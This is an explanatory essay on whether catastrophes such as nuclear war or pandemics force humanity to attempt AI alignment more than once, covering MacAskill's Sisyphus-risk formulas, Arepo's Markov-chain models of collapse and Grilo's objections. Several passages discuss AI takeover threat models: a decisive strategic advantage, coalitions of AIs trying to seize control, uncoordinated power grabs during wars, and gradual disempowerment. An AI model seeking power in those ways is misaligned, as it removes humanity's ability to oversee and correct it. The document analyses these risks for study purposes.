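# How work on non-AI catastrophic risks affects the number of chances to align advanced AI

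## What does it mean to count the chances to align advanced AI?

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people intend, so that the system does not seize control or cause disaster. It is most serious for superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. The AI transition is the period in which people first build superintelligence and either succeed or fail at aligning it. Going through this period once counts as one attempt.

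Most writing on the subject assumes that humanity will go through the transition to superintelligence only once. The philosopher William MacAskill has questioned that assumption. Suppose a civilisation builds superintelligence, aligns it, and some decades later suffers a nuclear war or a pandemic that destroys its industry, its computers and the aligned systems running on them. If the survivors' descendants recover, they will probably become able to build superintelligence again, and they will have to align it again. Work on nuclear war, pandemics or climate change can therefore change how many times humanity has to get alignment right, as well as saving lives directly. This effect depends on timing, because a catastrophe that strikes before the first superintelligence cannot add an attempt.

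Definitions of superintelligence differ little. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's wording, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Alignment has a narrower meaning than newcomers often expect. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) alignment as the technical problems of robustly directing superintelligent AIs at intended objectives. This definition doesn't specify whose objectives they are or whether the people who hold the systems are at peace with one another, so a world could solve alignment and still destroy itself in a war.

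### Why one failure may be final

The worry about having only one try concerns failures that people can't correct afterwards. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith 2024) describes it in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, roughly an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. Until an AI has that ability, people can survive a system with bad motives because it is too weak to win. After that, they depend on its motives. If those are bad and a takeover succeeds, nobody will be able to study the mistake and build a better version. Carlsmith treats the first moment when an AI has this advantage as the "first critical try".

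The implications of this are less clear than the phrase suggests. In Carlsmith's example, a person who sips from a new bottle of water also makes a critical try, since deadly poison would leave them no chance to learn. But poison is so unlikely that the sip is not frightening. So the lack of a second try is alarming only if there is some reason to think failure is likely. People can also learn from lesser failures, for instance by catching an AI attempting a takeover. They sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in settings close enough to the real one.

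The main disagreement is whether practice on weaker systems carries over to superintelligence. MIRI argues that many of the relevant problems do not naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, which leaves developers "little time to iterate". Others answer that developers will have aligned many generations of general systems before any of them outmatches humanity, and that each generation will provide evidence about the next. Both sides can accept that a successful takeover would be final, but they disagree about how much people will know by the time one becomes possible.

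A single AI transition may include several critical tries, because developers who get the first right may go on to build a stronger AI with the same advantage, and could fail with that one. The advantage may also belong to a group of systems. Carlsmith distinguishes the case where one AI could take over alone from the case where a group could do it by coordinating. He also describes cases in which many systems grab power without coordinating, over a short or long period, and humans lose control through the combined effect. An attempt covers the whole transition, including all of these cases. A civilisation that comes out of the transition with aligned superintelligence has got through every critical try along the way.

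### Extinction, collapse and recovery

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts such catastrophes by the kind of future that remains, which can be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). An AI takeover need not kill everyone to be an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it, perhaps while living in material comfort.

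The term "collapse" is ambiguous. A reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if it is both global and irreversible. A global collapse that people eventually recover from is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gave the example of an irreversible collapse in which a disaster brings down civilisation and also ruins the environment, making recovery impossible.

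MacAskill thinks most collapses would be recoverable. Even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left 8 million alive, he puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%. On the usual view, such a disaster would therefore be appalling for the people who live through it but matter much less for the very long run. MacAskill challenges the claim about the long run with his argument about repeated attempts.

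Recovery from a catastrophe adds a chance to align advanced AI only if the recovered civilisation builds advanced AI again. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a civilisation can recover, in the sense of regaining the capacity for a viable human future, without reproducing today's institutions or technologies. Such a civilisation might never build advanced AI. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives a reason to expect that it would. His Technological Completion Conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. If superintelligence is possible, a recovered civilisation that keeps doing science should therefore reach it again at some point, though the conjecture gives no date. Bostrom also lists recurrent collapse as one of four broad families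 of human futures, alongside extinction, plateau and posthumanity, so the idea that civilisation could rise more than once is older than the present debate about AI.

The usual view relies on the idea of a time of perils, the period in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet reached safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) summarises the standard claim as a "once-in-history" period during which civilisation either secures stability or perishes. The safe condition that would follow is existential security, which Ord describes as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*).

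The "stays low" part is essential, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain if it never falls. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving would be about 90% over a century, about 37% over a millennium, and almost zero over ten thousand years. A civilisation that still faces a risk of that size after aligning its superintelligence has not reached existential security, and a setback could return it to near the start of the time of perils. MacAskill disputes the "once" in "once-in-history".

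### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks, which come from remaining in a situation, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. A state risk builds up with every year of exposure. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. Unless people learn to deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. If the yearly probability is h, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. A step risk comes with a single event, and its size does not generally depend on how long the event takes. The creation of superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example.

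*Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risks of the pre-AI world to be low relative to the step risk from AI. Ord's rough estimates, which McAleese uses, are consistent with this. They put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in a million from asteroids. McAleese adds that total risk would probably stop rising soon after superintelligence arrived, either because the catastrophe had happened or because an aligned superintelligence could prevent all the others. If an aligned superintelligence does end the other risks, which is disputed, a second attempt at alignment would not be needed.

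If it does not, the state risks that remain after the AI transition help determine how often humanity has to face the step risk. A step risk faced repeatedly starts to behave like a state risk, except that it accumulates with each attempt rather than each year. If each attempt carries the same independent risk p, the chance of surviving n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Nuclear war can matter here even if it is very unlikely to kill everyone, because the survivors' descendants could have to face the step again.

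Some researchers doubt that AI risk comes as a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) challenges that view with an accumulative hypothesis. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one slow route, in which people hand more and more consequential decisions to AI systems until they can no longer realistically take them back. If the danger takes that form, an attempt at alignment has no sharp beginning or end, and counting attempts means counting periods of exposure. The count still works as an approximation, because a civilisation that loses its AI systems and later rebuilds them goes through such a period twice.

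### The count, case by case

The table gives the number of attempts for the main courses events could take.

| Course of events | Attempts | What existential security requires |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned ASI, with no setback before or after | One | That attempt succeeds |
| Extinction before ASI | None | Out of reach |
| Setback before ASI, then recovery | One, by a later society | That attempt succeeds |
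| Setback after aligned ASI, then recovery | Two or more | Every attempt succeeds |
| Successful AI takeover | One | Out of reach |
| Failed AI takeover that wrecks civilisation, then recovery | Two or more | A later attempt succeeds |

A setback before ASI neither uses up a chance to align it nor adds one, because nobody has yet made an attempt. If civilization recovers, a society with different institutions and perhaps different values will make the attempt, on a planet its predecessors have already mined. If civilization never recovers, no chances remain, as with extinction.

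A setback after aligned ASI adds another attempt at alignment, called a rerun, because the first success no longer protects anyone once the aligned systems are gone. If civilisation never recovers, there is no rerun, but the outcome is an existential catastrophe despite the earlier success.

Having more chances to align advanced AI is usually bad. An extra chance helps if the previous attempt failed, but most extra chances follow a success that was then lost. Civilisation has to succeed again and could fail, like a student who passes an exam, loses the certificate and has to resit. If each attempt carries an independent 10% risk of existential catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% when one success is needed, 81% when two in a row are needed, and about 73% when three are needed. How much this adds to total risk also depends on how likely a setback is, which takes a fuller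 model to estimate.

The failed takeover is the only scenario that gives people a true second attempt at alignment. MacAskill imagines a powerful coalition of AIs that tries to seize control and loses to humans, perhaps with aligned AIs on their side, but only after nuclear exchanges, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the near-complete destruction of the electrical grid. Alignment has failed, but people have survived and their descendants can try again. This is better than a successful takeover but far worse than catching the same systems early and shutting them down, which would also have let people try again and would have left their laboratories intact.

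Some disasters affect whether an attempt to align advanced AI succeeds without changing the number of attempts. Carlsmith notes that a war, a natural disaster or some other breakdown of social order could make a grab for power more likely to succeed, and so more attractive to many AI agents at once, even if they don't coordinate. A war during the AI transition could therefore cause an attempt to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, even if the war didn't set technology back.

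### How large must a setback be?

MacAskill defines a catastrophic setback as a catastrophe that sets civilisation's technology back by at least 100 years. Readers of his draft objected that this threshold may be too high. A ten-year setback could make humanity repeat much of the time of perils, and disasters of that size are plausibly more common. A lower threshold would require more detailed work, because exactly what people have lost matters when the setback is small.

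Using a fixed number of years lost to decide whether a setback forces a rerun can mislead in both directions. Suppose a civilisation aligns its first superintelligence in 2040, and a war in 2045 throws technology back to the level of 2035. That ten-year setback forces a rerun. If the war instead comes in 2200 and throws technology back to the level of 2090, the setback is 110 years, but the survivors may have nothing to repeat because civilisation already had aligned superintelligence at that level of technology.

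Discussion of the draft produced a better test for counting attempts, which drops the years and depends on whether the catastrophe takes a society from having aligned ASI to having none. This also separates the size of a setback from the death toll. A pandemic that killed most people would not force another attempt if some aligned systems kept running, but a war that killed far fewer could if it destroyed every data centre holding such a system. A society could also lose aligned ASI gradually. In one of MacAskill's more speculative scenarios, frightened societies ban advanced AI after a successful transition, birth rates keep falling, and by 2400 a few hundred million people live in low-tech states that can no longer make advanced chips. When population and industry eventually recover, people have to solve alignment again.

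MacAskill also corrected the point at which the first run ends. In his draft, it lasted until robust existential security, which he described as stable aligned superintelligence plus reasonably good global governance. A reader pointed out that this requires much more than building advanced AI, and that a civilisation that had achieved it would have much less to fear from later catastrophes. MacAskill agreed and moved the end of the run to the point where people have solved alignment, even for superintelligence, which he expects to happen before good global governance. He also conceded that treating alignment as either solved or unsolved is a simplification, since a catastrophe that struck when the problem was half solved would do much the same kind of damage.

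The correction matters because reruns happen in the gap between solving alignment and reaching existential security. Another commenter doubted MacAskill's assumption about which would come first. If good governance arrived before alignment, the gap might be short, leaving little time for a catastrophe to force humanity to attempt alignment again.

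## How much existential risk does having to repeat the attempt add?

In December 2025 MacAskill quantified the danger of having to repeat the AI transition. He calls it Sisyphus risk, after the man in Greek myth who must repeatedly push the same boulder uphill. It is the extra existential risk a civilisation faces because a setback could send it back through the time of perils.

In his model, the first attempt ends in existential catastrophe with probability p. If it succeeds, a catastrophic setback follows with probability q. The rerun after that setback ends in existential catastrophe with probability p₂.

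### One possible setback

Humanity can fail on the first attempt, with probability p. Or it can succeed (1 − p), suffer a setback (q), recover, and fail on the rerun (p₂). These two courses exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

Total risk = p + (1 − p) × q × p₂

The second term is the Sisyphus risk. MacAskill begins by assuming that the rerun is as dangerous as the first attempt, so p₂ = p. For p he uses Ord's estimate of total existential risk this century, about 1 in 6 or 17%, and he supposes that q is 10%. The added risk is 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total from 17% to 18.4%. As a quick approximation, he multiplies p by (1 + q). This omits the factor (1 − p), so it gives a relative increase of 10% instead of the full formula's 8% or so.

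Ord's 17% covers every cause of existential catastrophe, so it suits a rerun of the whole time of perils, in which people would face new nuclear arsenals and engineered pathogens as well as new AI. Ord's 10% for AI alone is better for estimating the risk added by one more attempt at alignment, and it gives 0.9 percentage points. Both results are rough because Ord's estimates cover a century, whereas MacAskill ends the first run when people solve alignment, which could happen decades sooner. Some of the 17% may be risk from the years after that.

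MacAskill assumes the 10% for q rather than deriving it from data. The added risk is proportional to q, so it would be 0.14 percentage points if q were 1% and 4.2 if q were 30%. It is also proportional to p₂. MacAskill suspects that a rerun would be more dangerous than the first attempt, and with p = 5%, p₂ = 20% and q = 10%, the added risk is 1.9 points, nearly 40% of the first-run risk. If one success guaranteed that later attempts would succeed too, p₂ would be zero and so would the Sisyphus risk.

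The formula also takes recovery for granted. Suppose civilisation recovers from a setback with probability r. Since a setback without recovery is itself an existential catastrophe, the added risk becomes:

(1 − p) × q × [(1 − r) + r × p₂]

With p, q and p₂ all at 10% and r at 95%, the added risk is 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.9. Failure to recover accounts for about a third of it. At r = 90%, failure to recover and the repeated attempt contribute about equally. MacAskill puts r well above 95%, so he can reasonably leave out failure to recover, but anyone with more serious doubts about recovery has as much reason to worry about it as about the repeated attempt.

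MacAskill also applies the formula to individual causes. For nuclear war, it gives a Sisyphus term several times larger than Ord's estimate of the direct risk.

### Repeated setbacks

A society that recovers from one setback and aligns superintelligence again could lose it in another setback. To allow for this, MacAskill assumes that p and q are the same in every run, and writes E for the probability of existential catastrophe in this run or any later one.

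A run can end in three ways. It ends in existential catastrophe with probability p, in existential security with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and in a setback with probability (1 − p)q. After a setback civilisation is back where it started, so its chance of eventual catastrophe is again E. Hence:

E = p + (1 − p)q × E

Collecting the terms in E on one side gives:

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

The expected number of attempts, N, follows from the same reasoning. There is always one attempt, and with probability (1 − p)q there is a setback, after which civilisation can expect another N:

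N = 1 + (1 − p)q × N, so N = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)q)

Comparing the two results shows that the eventual risk is the risk per attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts (E = p × N).

| Risk per attempt (p) | q = 10% | q = 25% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% (1.10 attempts) | 6.6% (1.31) | 9.5% (1.90) | 34% (6.9) |
| 10% | 11.0% (1.10) | 12.9% (1.29) | 18.2% (1.82) | 53% (5.3) |
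| 17% | 18.5% (1.09) | 21.5% (1.26) | 29.1% (1.71) | 67% (4.0) |
| 50% | 52.6% (1.05) | 57.1% (1.14) | 66.7% (1.33) | 91% (1.8) |

At q = 10%, allowing unlimited setbacks instead of just one hardly changes the risk. Ord's 17% rises to 18.5% rather than 18.4%, because two setbacks in a row are rare. At q = 50% and a small p, the eventual risk is nearly double the risk of one attempt. As q approaches 100%, E approaches 100% however small p is, since civilisation keeps repeating the attempt until it fails. A high p reduces the number of attempts only because fewer civilisations survive long enough to suffer a setback.

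Holding p and q constant is convenient but unrealistic. If the reruns all share a different risk p₂, the added term becomes (1 − p)q × p₂ / (1 − (1 − p₂)q). In MacAskill's example, where p is 5%, q is 20% and p₂ is 10%, counting all possible reruns instead of just the first raises the Sisyphus risk only from 1.9 to 2.3 percentage points. So when q is small, the risk in the first rerun matters much more than the risk in later ones.

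### Is it better to cut p or q?

People who want to lower the eventual risk can try to make each attempt safer, which lowers p, or try to prevent setbacks after a success, which lowers q. The derivatives of E measure how fast it changes when either of them changes slightly. With D standing for 1 − (1 − p)q, they are:

∂E/∂p = (1 − q) / D²

∂E/∂q = p(1 − p) / D²

Dividing the lower line by the upper one gives the value of a small cut in q relative to an equal cut in p:

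p(1 − p) / (1 − q)

At p = q = 10%, the ratio is 0.09 / 0.90, or one tenth. Direct calculation confirms this, since cutting p from 10% to 9% lowers the eventual risk by 1.09 points, while the same cut to q lowers it by 0.11. The effect of q is smaller because p applies in every run, whereas q applies only after a successful attempt, and a setback then does harm only if the rerun fails.

A cut in q is worth more than an equal cut in p only if q exceeds 1 − p(1 − p). This threshold is 91% at p = 10%, 84% at p = 20% and 75% at p = 50%. MacAskill finds it unintuitive that preventing setbacks becomes more valuable, relative to making each attempt safer, as p rises from 10% to 50%. He also shows that when p is above about 11%, a cut in q is worth at least a tenth as much as an equal cut in p, whatever the value of q.

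These derivatives count a cut in p in every run, although a collapse could wipe out the knowledge behind it. If the cuts in p and q both apply only to the present run, the derivatives become (1 − q)/D and p(1 − p)/D, and their ratio is unchanged. The ratio changes only if one kind of progress survives a collapse and the other doesn't, in which case the surviving kind gains a factor of N (1.1 at p = q = 10%).

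A more damaging objection, from a reader of MacAskill's draft, is that equal cuts in percentage points may be the wrong comparison. The reader thought percentage points might suit work on asteroids or supervolcanoes, but many other efforts reduce a risk by a fraction of its size. Doubling the resources for alignment research, for example, might remove the same fraction of the risk whether the risk is large or small. If q is 50% and p is 5%, cutting each by a tenth lowers q by five percentage points and p by only half a point.

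For equal proportional cuts, each derivative has to be multiplied by the quantity it refers to. A cut in q then does more good when q × p(1 − p) is greater than p × (1 − q). Dividing by p and rearranging gives:

q > 1 / (2 − p)

At p = 10% this threshold is about 0.53, far below the 0.91 that applies to equal cuts in percentage points. The table gives the value of a cut in p as a multiple of the value of an equal cut in q, measured both ways.

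| p | q | Equal cuts in points | Equal proportional cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 25% | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 75% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 10% | 3.6 | 18.0 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Measuring cuts in proportional terms also reverses MacAskill's unintuitive result. A higher p then makes cutting q less attractive, because the threshold rises from about 0.5 when p is tiny to 0.67 when p is 50%. At q = 10%, the value MacAskill uses most, cutting p is much more effective on either measure. The objection starts to matter when q is a quarter or more. Neither measure includes cost, and a tenth of q might be much cheaper to remove than a tenth of p.

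### Arepo's chain of civilisational states

Arepo, an EA Forum user, had already published more general models of repeated collapse. Arepo's starting point was that researchers who study collapse usually stop at the question of whether civilisation would recover. Ord, for example, has explained that for risks such as nuclear war and supervolcanoes he assumed collapse was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, but with a 90% chance of recovery. Including collapse in this way roughly doubled his estimates, but it treats the 90% of cases that end in recovery as if nothing had been lost. In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* (2022), Arepo asks how likely a recovered civilisation is to reach lasting safety, given that it might collapse again first.

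The models are Markov chains. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, which depend only on the present state. MacAskill's formula for E is a very small Markov chain in which civilisation keeps returning to one state, the attempt, until it reaches catastrophe or security.

Arepo's states represent levels of technology. A preindustrial civilisation can become industrial, and an industrial one can enter a time of perils, when it has weapons or other technology that could set it back or destroy it. From there it may go extinct, regress, or become multiplanetary, with at least two self-sustaining settlements isolated enough that some catastrophes would spare one of them. The good end state is interstellar, with settlements in at least two star systems, which Arepo treats as equivalent to existential security. Stagnation and permanent dystopia are represented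 as paths on which civilisation never becomes interstellar, rather than as separate states.

*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) made two changes to the original chain. It removed the "survival" state, which represented the desperate years just after a collapse, because research by Luisa Rodriguez suggested that humanity would almost certainly get through them. It also separated the current time of perils, which began with nuclear weapons in 1945, from all later ones. Later civilisations would have to get past their own versions of the Cuban missile crisis to return to today's level, and they would have little or no fossil fuel, though they could learn from a predecessor's ruins and mistakes.

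In 2024 Arepo released a calculator for this chain and filled it in with illustrative guesses. Each input in the table is the chance that the state at the top comes next after the state on the left. The last column contains the results.

| From | Extinction | Preindustrial | Industrial | Future perils | Multiplanetary | Interstellar | Chance of eventually reaching the stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
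| Today | 7% | 7% | 14% | 21% | 46% | 5% | 0.52 |
| Preindustrial | 15% | – | 85% | – | – | – | 0.23 |
| Industrial | 2% | – | – | 98% | – | – | 0.27 |
| Future perils | 22% | 22% | 42% | – | 13% | 1% | 0.28 |
| Multiplanetary | 3% | 0% | 1% | 25% | – | 71% | 0.78 |

The last column comes from solving five equations together, one for each state. Each equation sets the chance of success from a state equal to the average of the chances from the states that could come next, weighted by how likely each is, with extinction counting as 0 and interstellar as 1. For example, a preindustrial civilisation has to become industrial, enter a time of perils and then succeed from there, so its chance is 0.85 × 0.98 × 0.28, or 0.23.

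Arepo then compares collapse with extinction. Extinction today would reduce the 0.52 to zero, while a fall to a preindustrial state would reduce it to 0.23, a loss of 0.29. On these inputs, preventing a collapse to preindustrial conditions is worth 56% as much as preventing an equally likely extinction. Even for a fall to the start of a new time of perils, with industry largely intact, the figure is 47%.

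On these inputs, the chance of failure from today is 48%, of which only 7 percentage points come from immediate extinction. About 31 points come from civilisations that suffer a setback in the current time of perils and never become interstellar, and the remaining 10 or so from those that become multiplanetary first and fail later. The 31 points are far more than MacAskill's 1.4, but the two figures measure different things. Arepo counts setbacks both before and after superintelligence, gives them a combined chance of 42%, and assumes that later civilisations have much worse odds.

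### Worse odds with each reboot

The simple chain gives every future time of perils the same odds. In the decay model in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, Arepo labels each state with the number of collapses before it, so the odds can worsen with each reboot. They would worsen mainly because each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach.

How quickly the odds worsen from one try to the next affects what people should do now. If they worsen quickly, humanity has only a few tries, however much time it has. Arepo calls civilisations in this position count-limited rather than time-limited. Speeding up recovery then matters less than leaving each successor with better prospects, and a war that destroys reusable materials is worse than a pandemic that leaves them intact. If the odds worsen slowly but each try has a low chance of success, humanity might need hundreds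 of tries. Mild harms that persist through all of them, such as toxic metals building up in ecosystems, could then add up to a large loss.

A still more detailed version divides the time of perils into years of technological progress, so that it can also count small setbacks. In Arepo's toy example, if the yearly risk of a major collapse is 0.2%, a depression that sets progress back ten years adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of collapse before civilisation becomes multiplanetary. If a collapse lowers the odds of success by a fifth, the depression reduces the long-term value of the future by about 0.4%. That is small compared with extinction, but depressions are much more common.

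Arepo's full calculator implements these ideas with around 65 parameters, most of which shape the curves for how risk changes as technology advances. Arepo published a pessimistic run and an optimistic one. A third came from David Denkenberger, co-founder of ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after global catastrophes.

| | Arepo, pessimistic | Denkenberger | Arepo, optimistic |
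|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the stars from today | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| From a preindustrial state after one collapse | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| From an industrial state after one collapse | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Cost of falling to preindustrial, relative to extinction | 44% | 27% | 17% |
| Cost of falling to industrial, relative to extinction | 35% | 9% | 2% |

In the pessimistic run, which is closer to Arepo's own best guess, the chance of success from a time of perils falls from 0.38 today to 0.25 after one collapse, 0.12 after two, 0.04 after three and 0.01 after four. MacAskill's formula for E treats p as constant, so it can't represent this decline.

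Arepo admits that the inputs are guesses and warns against taking any single output seriously. Six people, including Arepo, have shared inputs for the simple calculator, some of them off the cuff. Solving the chain for each set gives a chance of reaching the stars that ranges from 0.17 to 0.98 starting from today, and from 0.02 to 0.96 starting from a preindustrial state. Because the results vary so much, the calculators can't settle how bad a collapse would be. They are more useful for finding out which assumption two people disagree about. They also expose an assumption that often goes unstated. A funder who pays only for work against extinction, for the sake of the long-term future, is implicitly assuming that lesser catastrophes do little to change humanity's final prospects or are much harder to prevent.

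### How the models treat AI

None of these models represents the development of AI in detail. MacAskill's comes closest because he defines the setback by its timing relative to the AI transition, but he represents the transition itself by a single number, p. Arepo's models have much more detail about industry, resources and space settlement, and less about AI. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* lists this as a limitation but explains that it is partly deliberate, because others had already studied AI risk more closely and Arepo wanted the models to cover worlds where AI is harder to build or less transformative than many people expect. The calculators have no separate state for AI, so users have to include its dangers in the general chance of extinction.

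Arepo's sketched remedy is to duplicate the states, with one set for before advanced AI and another for after. Advanced AI would soon bring extinction, lasting security, or a world that carries on with a powerful new tool. In the last case, Arepo would assign a much lower probability to extinction from AI in every later time of perils. MacAskill instead assumes that a rerun carries something like the original risk. If Arepo's sketch is right, p₂ is small and most of the Sisyphus risk from AI disappears, although collapse could still be very harmful for the other reasons in Arepo's models.

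Arepo has said that the simple calculator fits MacAskill's concern quite well if "multiplanetary" is read as "post-AGI" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). On that reading, Arepo's inputs give a civilisation that has got through the AI transition a 26% chance of falling back, compared with MacAskill's 10%. Its chance of eventual failure is 22%, and 19 of those 22 points come from falling back. Arepo chose the inputs with settlements on other planets in mind, so they are not estimates of q, but they show how much a setback can matter when later civilisations have poor odds.

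### If extinction is very unlikely, do repeated catastrophes matter?

Vasco Grilo, another EA Forum writer, doubts that any of this is important. He estimates the yearly probability of human extinction from nuclear war, leaving aside transformative AI, at about 6 in a trillion, and his estimates for asteroids and supervolcanoes are lower still. By his calculation, Ord's assumptions imply a risk of extinction from nuclear war more than 800,000 times as high. Grilo argues that if one such catastrophe is extremely unlikely, the chance of two is that probability squared, so a model of repeated catastrophes describes a negligible risk.

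Grilo adds that even human extinction might not be final, because another intelligent species could evolve after a repeat of the event that killed the dinosaurs. He assumes this would take 132 million years on average and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years, which gives a 0.05% chance that no such species appears in time. Arepo thinks the Earth will become too hot for intelligent life in 100 to 500 million years. Using those figures in Grilo's formula raises that chance to between 2% and 47%. Arepo also doubts that evolution would reliably produce high intelligence a second time.

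Arepo's main reply is that the models don't depend on extinction being likely. A war that doesn't cause extinction can still lower humanity's prospects by setting civilisation back so far that it is exposed to natural disasters and disease for millennia. It can also leave later civilisations so short of fuel and metals that they spend centuries or millennia in a time of perils, able to make dangerous pathogens but unable to settle other planets.

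Arepo's test runs of the full calculator partly support this. When Arepo took the pessimistic run and removed the danger of direct extinction that grows with technology from every time of perils, the chance of reaching the stars rose only from 38% to 39%. Removing the danger of a fall to an industrial state from just the current time of perils raised it to 50%. Extinction matters much more in the multiplanetary state. When Arepo removed direct extinction there as well as from the times of perils, the chance rose to 56%. The overall outlook therefore depends on extinction risk, but the harm of collapse relative to extinction hardly changes with it. A fall to a preindustrial state is 44% as bad as extinction in the original run, and 45% as bad with direct extinction removed from both kinds of state. MacAskill's formula doesn't need extinction to be likely either, because q is the probability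 of a setback, which needn't bring humanity close to dying out.

Grilo's reply is more relevant, because it concerns collapse itself. He thinks permanent collapse would require enormous losses of both people and infrastructure. He puts the probability that the climatic effects of a nuclear war kill half the world's population before 2050 at about 3 in a million. He also points out that pandemics leave buildings and machines standing, so infrastructure would fail only if people were too afraid of infection to maintain it. If q were 3 in a million, then with p and p₂ at 10% the Sisyphus risk would be about 3 in ten million, which is small enough to ignore. But Grilo's estimates explicitly leave out transformative AI, and the setbacks in MacAskill's model come after superintelligence. By then, AI may have made pathogens easier to design and an arms race may have enlarged nuclear arsenals, or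 aligned systems may have made both dangers much smaller.

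## What does a catastrophe before superintelligence change?

A nuclear war in 2030, before anyone had built superintelligence, would not give humanity an extra attempt at alignment. It could still lower the chance of success, because civilisation might never recover, or the people who eventually made the attempt might be worse at it than people today.

The cost can be compared with that of a setback after a success. With p and r as before, let p₂ be the risk in whatever attempt a recovered society makes, whether that is a rerun or the first attempt anyone has made. Without a setback, humanity gets through the AI transition with probability 1 − p. A setback before ASI replaces this with r(1 − p₂). A society that has already aligned its ASI has got through, so a setback takes its chance from 1 to the same r(1 − p₂). Leaving aside any later setbacks, the losses are:

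Loss before ASI = (1 − p) − r(1 − p₂)

Loss after aligned ASI = 1 − r(1 − p₂)

With p and p₂ at 10% and r at 95%, the first is 4.5 percentage points and the second is 14.5. The difference is p whatever the values of p₂ and r, because a society that has not yet made the attempt still faces that risk. A reader of MacAskill's draft made the same point in terms of value. If a 10% risk lies ahead, the world is worth only 90% of what it will be worth once the risk has passed, so preventing a setback matters more the further humanity is through the transition.

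When p₂ equals p, the loss from a catastrophe before ASI shrinks to (1 − p)(1 − r), which comes entirely from failure to recover. After a success, failure to recover accounts for about a third of the loss. The table shows what happens when the later society's odds differ from today's, with r fixed at 95%.

| Risk now (p) | Risk for the later society (p₂) | Loss from a setback before ASI | Loss from a setback after aligned ASI |
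|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | −0.3 points | 9.8 points |
| 10% | 10% | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| 10% | 20% | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 30% | 23.5 | 33.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 19.0 | 24.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 52.5 |
| 50% | 30% | −16.5 | 33.5 |

If the later society faces twice the risk, a setback before ASI costs three times as much as it did with equal odds. It is then more than half as costly as a setback after aligned ASI, instead of less than a third. MacAskill's own example has p at 5% and p₂ at 20%, and there the early catastrophe costs almost four fifths as much as the late one. So people who think that today's society is handling AI unusually well have strong reasons to prevent catastrophes at either time, even though only the later kind adds an attempt. (Using one p₂ for both columns is a simplification. Survivors of a collapse after ASI might at least know that alignment had worked once.)

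### AI timelines and exposure

The losses above apply only if a catastrophe happens, and the chance of one before ASI depends on how long ASI takes to arrive. Will Aldred, an EA Forum contributor, gave an example in which the yearly risk of nuclear conflict is 0.5%. The chance of a conflict before transformative AI is then 22% (1 − 0.995^50) if transformative AI is 50 years away, and 7% if it is 15 years away. Aldred concluded that shorter timelines make work on nuclear war, and on everything else except AI, less important. This conclusion rests on the disputed assumption that the arrival of AI changes everything about the other risks.

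Both of Aldred's timelines are longer than many forecasts made in late 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had given even odds that AI able to replace those researchers would arrive before 2029.

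Other people read the same evidence more cautiously. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of the automated researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could surpass the experts in them, and the METR report has no evidence about how long that would take.

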